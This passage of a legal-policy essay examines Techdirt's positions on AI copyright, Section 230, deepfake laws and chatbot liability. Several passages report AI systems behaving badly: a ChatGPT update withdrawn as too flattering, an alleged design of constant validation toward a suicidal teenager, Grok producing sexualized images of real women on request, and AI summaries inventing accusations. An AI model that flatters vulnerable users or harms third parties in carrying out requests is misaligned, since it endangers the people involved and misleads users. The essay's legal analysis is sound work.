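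Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, brought by 13 authors over the training of Meta's Llama models. Meta won mainly because the authors had offered no real evidence that the models hurt their sales. Chhabria wrote that training on protected books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He also criticized Alsup for comparing complaints about competition from AI to complaints about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because an AI product lets one person turn out countless competing books. He left open a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

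The companies lost the third case. ROSS Intelligence, a legal research startup, had trained its search tool on Westlaw's summaries of court decisions. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was not fair use, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use remains open. The cost of the suit had forced ROSS to close in 2021, which supports Techdirt's warning that copyright protects incumbents. But ROSS was also a direct rival that trained its tool on Westlaw's own work, and few theories of fair use protect that.

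All three courts treated training as copying that needs a justification. They partly accepted Copia's fallback position but not its main one.

### Whether a flood of AI books counts as harm

Chhabria's concern about competing books is the best reply to Techdirt. A human reader who learns from romances may write a few in a lifetime, while a model can write thousands in a day. Together, those books could make romance writing a poor way to earn a living, even if none of them copies a sentence from Quinn. Copyright law might then fail to give people a reason to write, which is its purpose.

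The Copyright Office endorsed this theory, known as market dilution, in a draft report released on May 9, 2025. It concluded that whether training is fair use depends on which works a developer used, where they came from, and what controls exist on the output. But using "vast troves" of works commercially to make competing content, especially through illegal access, goes beyond fair use, according to the passage quoted in Axios' *AI copyright report sparks new fight* (2025).

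Techdirt answered by republishing an EFF post, *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use*. The EFF objected that the office had confused training a model with what people later do with it, and that no court had endorsed market dilution. The Bridgerton example comes from this post. The EFF doubted that Quinn's fans would accept just any romance in place of hers, and said that sales lost to original, non-infringing books are not a harm copyright should prevent. A law review article, *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, goes further and calls the market dilution theory unconstitutional.

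Chhabria endorsed the theory in *Kadrey* soon afterward, so the point about precedent is out of date. The point about evidence still holds. In 2023, Amazon limited self-publishers to three new titles a day, which suggests a glut of books but doesn't show that human authors sold fewer. Quinn is also a convenient example for the EFF, because a famous author has loyal readers. An unknown writer of formulaic romances or a composer of background music is much easier to replace.

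On May 10, the day after the report appeared, President Trump fired Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office. Representative Joe Morelle linked the two events, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Trump sacked Copyright Office director a day after she refused to rubber-stamp Elon Musk's plan to train AI models*. The timing suggests a connection, but Trump had already fired her superior, the Librarian of Congress, the day before the report came out. Perlmutter sued, arguing that only the Librarian could remove her, according to Michigan Public (2025), and that September an appeals court let her return to work while the case continued. The EFF post on Techdirt mentions the matter only as "a set of controversial job terminations". The EFF thought the report was wrong whoever ran the office, but its post should have said more about a president's power to dismiss an official who may have displeased AI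 companies.

### Who owns what AI makes

Masnick took a position on works without a human author long before chatbots. In 2011 Techdirt published photographs that a macaque in Indonesia had taken of itself with British photographer David Slater's camera. Slater's agency asked the site to remove them. Masnick refused, because Slater hadn't pressed the shutter and a monkey can't hold a copyright, so the pictures were probably in the public domain. Slater answered that he had set up the camera and created the conditions for the shot. The Copyright Office later listed a photograph taken by a monkey as an example of something it would not register. In 2018 an appeals court threw out a suit that an animal rights group had brought in the macaque's name, but no court ruled on Slater's own claim.

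The courts applied the same principle in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, an appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Thaler had disclaimed any creative role, so the courts didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute. The Copyright Office considers prompts alone generally not enough, but says people can own the parts they write, edit or arrange. People who claim authorship because they refined a prompt are making the same argument Slater made about setting up the shot.

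Copia wants AI output to go straight into the public domain. Its reply comment offered this as an answer to people who resent companies that train on works for free and then claim exclusive rights to the results. AI companies and their customers would lose those rights, which counts against the charge that Copia simply favors the industry. The proposal would also give a film studio that wants to own its scripts a reason to keep paying writers. It would do little for an illustrator whose clients only want a cheap picture and don't care who owns it.

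### A new right in voices and faces

Copyright doesn't cover a person's voice or face. The NO FAKES Act, a Senate bill, would create a federal property right over digital replicas, which are computer-generated imitations of a real person's voice or likeness. People could sue those who distribute unauthorized replicas or offer tools designed mainly to make them, and platforms would have to take replicas down after a complaint.

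Performers have a strong case for some law like this. A studio or a stranger can now produce a new song in a singer's voice without hiring the singer, and state laws vary. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, gathered more than 16,000 signatures for the bill, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). YouTube and TikTok support it too.

Techdirt's main criticism came from another EFF post, *NO FAKES – A Dream For Lawyers, A Nightmare For Everyone Else* (2024). Because the new right would count as intellectual property, Section 230 would not protect platforms. A platform that received a complaint would have to remove every copy or risk large penalties, even though it often couldn't tell whether the complaint was true. The EFF expected platforms to install automatic filters, which are bad at recognizing jokes. The bill exempted parody and "bona fide"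 news, but the EFF asked who would decide whether a citizen journalist qualified.

The sponsors have fixed part of this problem. The 2024 bill gave speakers no simple way to contest a removal and made them go to court within 14 days, while the 2026 version includes a counter-notice system. But a platform could still owe up to $750,000 per work, so it will delete a clip that earns it a few cents rather than risk the penalty. The EFF complained in June 2026 that the bill doesn't protect a platform that makes an honest mistake about what is satire.

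Some critics think the exemptions are too generous. *NO FAKES Act*, a University of Akron law blog post, proposes limiting every exemption to replicas that don't deceive people, since a fake interview in a news program can mislead viewers as badly as one in an advertisement. This would keep obvious parody exempt but not the most harmful fakes, though filters can't detect deception any better than they detect jokes. The committee approved the bill on June 18, 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it on the Senate floor on September 30, but Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a narrower law on intimate images, passed in 2025.

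### Paying for access

News publishers have sought payment from technology companies since well before AI. Critics call such payments link taxes, because a search engine or social network has to pay for linking to news. When the Copyright Office considered a special right for press publishers in 2021, Copia opposed it in a filing, and the office recommended against it the next year. In 2023, Canada passed a law requiring such payments. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there, so publishers lost the readers those links had brought.

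That is good evidence against taxing links, but it applies poorly to AI, because a link sends a reader to the publisher, while a chatbot's answer may replace the visit. Noble conceded this in a second Techdirt post in June 2026, and also acknowledged that AI crawlers can overload websites and even take them offline.

Noble criticized the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. One of its working groups is designing signals that a site could use to refuse to have its pages used for AI, and some countries might make these signals binding. Another is developing a way for crawlers to prove their identity cryptographically. This would help sites stop abusive bots, but Noble fears that sites would admit only crawlers on an approved list and charge for a place on it, which would shut out archivists, researchers and startups. This fear is realistic and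 close to Masnick's worry about walling off the web. Noble does not explain how a small site should pay for crawler traffic in the meantime.

California's AB 412 would require developers to identify and disclose the registered copyrighted works in their training data, but not to pay for them. In *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), another EFF post on the site, Joe Mullin argues that nobody could comply. The Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works, and some registrations don't include a public copy to compare against. The bill would also apply to hobbyists who adapt an existing model and share it.

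Mullin is persuasive about feasibility but less so in arguing that rights holders already have the tools they need. Authors can't sue over a use they don't know about, and many learned that their books were in a pirated training set only after a journalist published a searchable list. Requiring developers to name the datasets they used, but not to check each work in them, would give authors much of what they need at a far lower cost.

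### OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled OpenAI's and had reportedly cost far less to train. OpenAI, which had defended training its own models on other people's work, suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The technology site 404 Media ran the headline *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole From Us*. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation but gave no details, Fortune reported.

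The arguments in Copia's 2023 filings apply equally to OpenAI and DeepSeek. If software may read any work to learn from it, DeepSeek's software may read ChatGPT's answers, and if AI output is in the public domain, OpenAI has no copyright in those answers to enforce. Masnick's defense of open-weight models supports the same conclusion. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley made a similar legal argument, telling Business Insider (2025) that DeepSeek "didn't take anything copyrighted by OpenAI" and that courts would probably not enforce terms of service that forbid customers to compete.

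OpenAI can still close the accounts of customers it suspects of distillation. The Copia filings are about what copyright may forbid, so they don't cover whether a company must keep serving those customers. Masnick has criticized publishers for blocking AI crawlers, but they could defend themselves on the same grounds. He could answer that a public web page is different from a paid service, but many of the publishers now putting up barriers would like to become paid services too.

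## Who should answer for what AI says and shows

### Recommending what other people made

Lawsuits over Section 230 often depend on who created the harmful material. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, relatives of people who died in Islamic State attacks sued Google because YouTube had hosted and recommended the group's videos. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 protected the company, according to the Knight Institute's *Gonzalez v. Google LLC*. The families told the Supreme Court that YouTube was creating its own content by choosing which videos to show a viewer.

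Copia sided with Google in January 2023, along with a startup advocacy group and a man who runs a small social media server. In *Brief Amicus Curiae* (2023), Cathy Gellis argued that no service can display anything without deciding what to display and where, and that even an alphabetical list is the work of an algorithm. She argued that if choosing what to display counted as creating it, Section 230 would protect nobody, including Techdirt, which uses software to arrange its comments by readers' votes.

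Gellis proposed that the creator of content is whoever made it objectionable. Her example was Roommates.com, a roommate-finding site that made users answer questions about protected traits such as sex. A court held that the site could be liable for those answers but not for what users chose to write in an open comment box.

The Supreme Court avoided the question in May 2023, sending *Gonzalez* back without interpreting Section 230. In a companion case against Twitter, it held unanimously that running a service terrorists also use does not amount to aiding their attacks. Senator Ron Wyden and former representative Christopher Cox, who wrote the law, said the companies "do not have Section 230 to thank" (Wyden and Cox, 2023). They had also filed in support of Google, according to NetChoice's *Gonzalez v. Google Pro Google Amicus Summaries* (2023).

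Lower courts have since narrowed the protection. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability but not immunity from being sued. Masnick wrote on Techdirt that the ruling removed the law's main benefit, which was getting bad cases dismissed as early as possible.

### Text that a model composes

In March 2023 Jess Miers, a lawyer, argued in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* that a chatbot resembles a search engine. Courts had already applied Section 230 to Google's search snippets and suggested search terms because both derive from what others have written. ChatGPT, she wrote, also draws on other people's text and produces nothing until a user types a prompt, and she compared its prompt box to the open comment box on Roommates.com. A company that programmed in unlawful answers would lose the protection,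 and she acknowledged that courts were starting to allow claims about defective product design. One reader complained that the post did not disclose her affiliation with Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group.

Masnick found her case convincing. Later that year, in Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*, he criticized a Senate proposal to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI. He asked where to draw the line between a Google snippet and a chatbot's answer, since both turn a request and a mass of scraped text into a summary. He thought responsibility should fall on the person who prompts for a falsehood or publishes it. He also thought that Google would probably still win a defamation suit over an automated summary without Section 230, because an algorithm can't know that a statement is false, but that a startup might go broke before it won.

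One case he mentioned went roughly as he expected. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim, but the case still took almost two years.

Wyden and Cox disagree with Masnick about Section 230, their own law. They point out that it does not protect anyone who creates content "even in part", and they say generative AI creates content by definition. Miers, whose argument Masnick relied on in his 2023 post, has since largely given it up and moved toward Wyden and Cox's view. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), she said that developers express their editorial framing through chatbots, which makes the companies at least partial creators and puts them outside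 Section 230. She now favors a new immunity designed for AI, with protection for a company whose user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards.

As of January 2026, US courts had not settled who is legally responsible for what AI says and shows, according to *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026). A German regional court has since ruled on a similar question under German law. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the court issued an interim injunction on May 28, 2026, and held Google directly liable.

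Glyn Moody described the court's reasoning on Techdirt in July. The system had confused the publishers with other companies and made accusations that appeared in none of the linked sources, so the court treated those accusations as Google's own statements. Google argued that users could check the results, but the judges did not accept that this was the users' job. A made-up claim also has no source to check. The publishers had sent Google a warning letter too, so after that it could hardly say it did not know.

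The case is very close to the one Masnick imagined in 2023, but the line he considered so hard to draw is fairly clear here. A summary passes on someone else's words when it repeats an accusation from a web page, but not when it invents one. Gellis's test gives the same result, because Google's software supplied the objectionable part.

Moody did not attack the ruling, but he warned that companies might withdraw chatbots from countries that adopt it, since nobody can guarantee correct answers. He then quoted the security writer Bruce Schneier, who would accept that outcome. Google said it would appeal the ruling.

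AI agents raise the question of responsibility again because they act as well as write. In August 2026, Masnick discussed a Ninth Circuit ruling that, under the federal hacking law, a person accesses a computer, not the AI agent. He agreed on Techdirt that the hard part is working out which person.

### Masnick's Impossibility Theorem

Miers ended her 2023 post with Masnick's argument that nobody can moderate content well at scale. He made it in November 2019 in *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem*, a title that plays on economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting systems, though Masnick offered reasons rather than a formal proof. People whose posts a service removes will usually object, and many decisions require judgment about context that general rules can't capture. When he asked a conference of moderation specialists to rule on eight cases, they did not agree unanimously on any.

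His last reason is that even a low error rate produces many mistakes at a large scale. A moderator who gets 99.9% of decisions right makes one mistake in every 1,000. Facebook users were uploading 350 million photos a day, so the same error rate would produce 350,000 mistakes a day. A journalist can easily find a few of them and ask why Facebook missed them.

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning. A detector that was right about 99.9% of users would miss 1,200 of the people at risk and wrongly flag about 800,000 others, so two of every five people it flagged would not be in danger. Real detectors are less accurate, and a rule that punished every miss would push companies to flag even more people.

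The theorem applies less well when a company controls its own model. Facebook has to judge photos that strangers upload, but OpenAI trains the system that writes the answers, can test it before release and can change how it behaves for everyone at once. In April 2025 it withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the model was too flattering. That was a design fault, and calling it one of many unavoidable misjudgments would have been a poor excuse. When a chatbot declines to discuss suicide methods, a novelist or a nurse may lose a useful answer, but no outside author loses a post.

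The theorem also doesn't show who should pay for the mistakes that remain. Hospitals make unavoidable errors too, but patients can still sue over careless ones. Masnick wrote that he was not arguing that companies should do nothing or that they couldn't do better.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother sued the company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI. Families had filed six such suits by mid-October, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025).

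Techdirt's fullest answer is *Human Problems*, a March 2026 guest essay by Miers and three other legal scholars, Kevin Frazier, Brian Frye and Michael Goodyear. They repeat the moral panic argument, then turn to causation. To win a negligence case, a family must show that the death would not have happened without the chatbot and that the link between the chatbot and the death is close enough for the law to recognize. The scholars think most claims fail the second requirement because suicide has many causes. They note that Setzer had been anxious, depressed and short of sleep, that there was a gun in his home, and that the chatbot had cut off earlier conversations about suicide. They would rather spend money on mental health care and on keeping guns away from people at risk.

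The families reply that the companies designed the harm into their products. In their complaint, the Raines allege that OpenAI designed the version Adam used to maximize engagement through constant validation, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted text but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. If that is true, the difficulty of moderation hardly explains the failure.

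State officials make a similar case. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users.

The scholars are right that a death after a conversation doesn't prove the conversation caused it. But the law doesn't require a single cause, and a careful designer would expect some users to be vulnerable. The comparison with video games is also weak here, because a court can read a chatbot's messages to a particular boy, while researchers had to look for the effects of games in crime statistics.

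Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the Setzer case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025. She wrote that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage", and she accepted that the company could raise its users' right to receive speech, so her ruling was less final than Slashdot's title, *Judge Rejects Claim AI Chatbots Protected By First Amendment*, suggests. She let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies settled with the family in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

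The argument that the First Amendment protects AI output has a serious basis. American courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, and Gellis argued in the *Gonzalez* brief that a service keeps its editorial rights when it automates its choices. People also have a right to read, whoever or whatever wrote the text. But this defense fits badly with Section 230, because if a chatbot's answers are the company's own expression, they are hardly content that somebody else provided. A company could still rely on the First Amendment alone, but it does not stop all suits over defamation or negligence.

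### Age checks and companion bots

Techdirt's writers also warn about how companies respond to lawsuits. The Raines asked for age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Techdirt's *OpenAI's Answer To ChatGPT-Related Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) blamed such demands for OpenAI's plan to scan conversations and report some users to the police. The privacy concern is fair, but OpenAI had said it was referring threats against other people to the police, not self-harm cases. Character.AI is a better example for the warning, because in November 2025 it stopped letting anyone under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

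The GUARD Act would require something similar by law. It would ban companion chatbots for minors and create criminal penalties for companies that let minors use companions that produce sexual content, according to Congressman Blake Moore's office in *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) noted that the Senate version was awaiting a vote in late June 2026.

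In *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026), which Techdirt republished, EFF welcomed amendments that limited the bill to AI companions. But it objected that adults would have to prove their age with financial records or a verified phone account, and that many people have neither. The bill's definition of a companion includes systems that respond to "emotional disclosures", which might cover a customer service bot that sympathizes with an angry caller. With fines of up to $250,000 per violation, a small developer would find it safest to block all teenagers. Parents could not choose to let a lonely child practice conversation with a companion.

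The EFF preferred "targeted enforcement against bad actors". A reader asked what that would mean, since any enforcement seemed likely to raise the same objections. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, is one answer. It requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets injured people sue, but it does not ban minors. This would address much of what the families complain about with less harm to other users, although a company still has to estimate who is a child.

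### Synthetic images

In September 2024 California adopted two laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings. AB 2839 let people sue over deceptive election content, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement using an imitation of her voice, challenged both. Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks. In August 2025 he struck down AB 2655 under Section 230 and AB 2839 under the First Amendment.

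Techdirt's usual arguments are strong here. A person made the video, the platform only hosted it, and the state was regulating political speech just before an election, when a wrongful removal can't be undone in time. Fake recordings can still deceive voters, but existing fraud and defamation law covers some of the worst cases, and opponents can answer a false advertisement publicly.

A person shown in fake pornography can't undo the harm by responding to it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without the subject's consent. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Masnick feared that people would use this rule to remove lawful material. The act gives the person who posted an image no procedure to contest its removal, and it protects platforms from liability if they remove lawful material in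 good faith. Donald Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

Victims have good reason to want a deadline. At the start of 2026, users of X asked its chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs and post the results under the women's own messages. Some researchers estimated that requests reached 6,700 an hour, and each new picture sent the victim another notification, according to Lawfare. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who has campaigned for years against this kind of abuse, said in The Politic's *Undressed by Algorithm* that Grok had easily contributed enough to lose Section 230 protection. Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass* quotes Wyden saying the same. Yet the industry is not alone in fearing that people would misuse the act's removal rule. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative,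 the victims' group that Franks leads, opposed the rule for that reason.

Many of Grok's bikini pictures probably fall outside the act, because it defines an intimate image by visible nudity, as Talking Points Memo's *Will Musk's Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images* explains.

Platforms have had to meet the deadline only since May 19, 2026, so it is too early to judge how often people abuse the rule. Abuse is also hard to measure because the act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how many are false. The Federal Trade Commission can penalize a platform that leaves an image up, but nobody has a similar duty to look for lawful pictures that were removed. Enforcement cases alone will therefore provide little evidence about Masnick's fear. A way to appeal removals and a public count of them would help without making victims wait.

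### Facial recognition and invented citations

Techdirt objects to some uses of AI. Tim Cushing, a regular writer, has long criticized both police use of facial recognition and Clearview AI, a company that copied billions of photographs from websites to build a search engine for faces. When the American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under Illinois's biometric privacy law, the company claimed that collecting and analyzing public photographs was protected speech. A state judge refused to dismiss the case in 2021. She accepted that some speech was involved but thought the state's interest in privacy justified the law. Under a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies.

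Clearview's claim resembles Copia's argument that software may read whatever a person may read. Copia could answer that it was discussing copyright and that Clearview violated people's privacy by identifying them. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on what the software does after reading, and authors object to the same thing in AI training.

Invented citations are an easier case for Masnick's view that the person who publishes a chatbot's words should answer for them. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but lawyers have to make sure their filings are accurate. They could have looked up the cases in minutes, and the court did not need to decide whether OpenAI was also at fault.

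The rule is harder to apply to people who can't afford a lawyer and don't know where to check a citation. It is also too lenient on companies that market AI tools to lawyers as reliable. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues found that commercial legal research tools gave false or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions, even though some vendors had advertised that their tools eliminated or avoided invented citations. Lawyers who use these tools should still check the cases, but vendors should be responsible for what they advertise.
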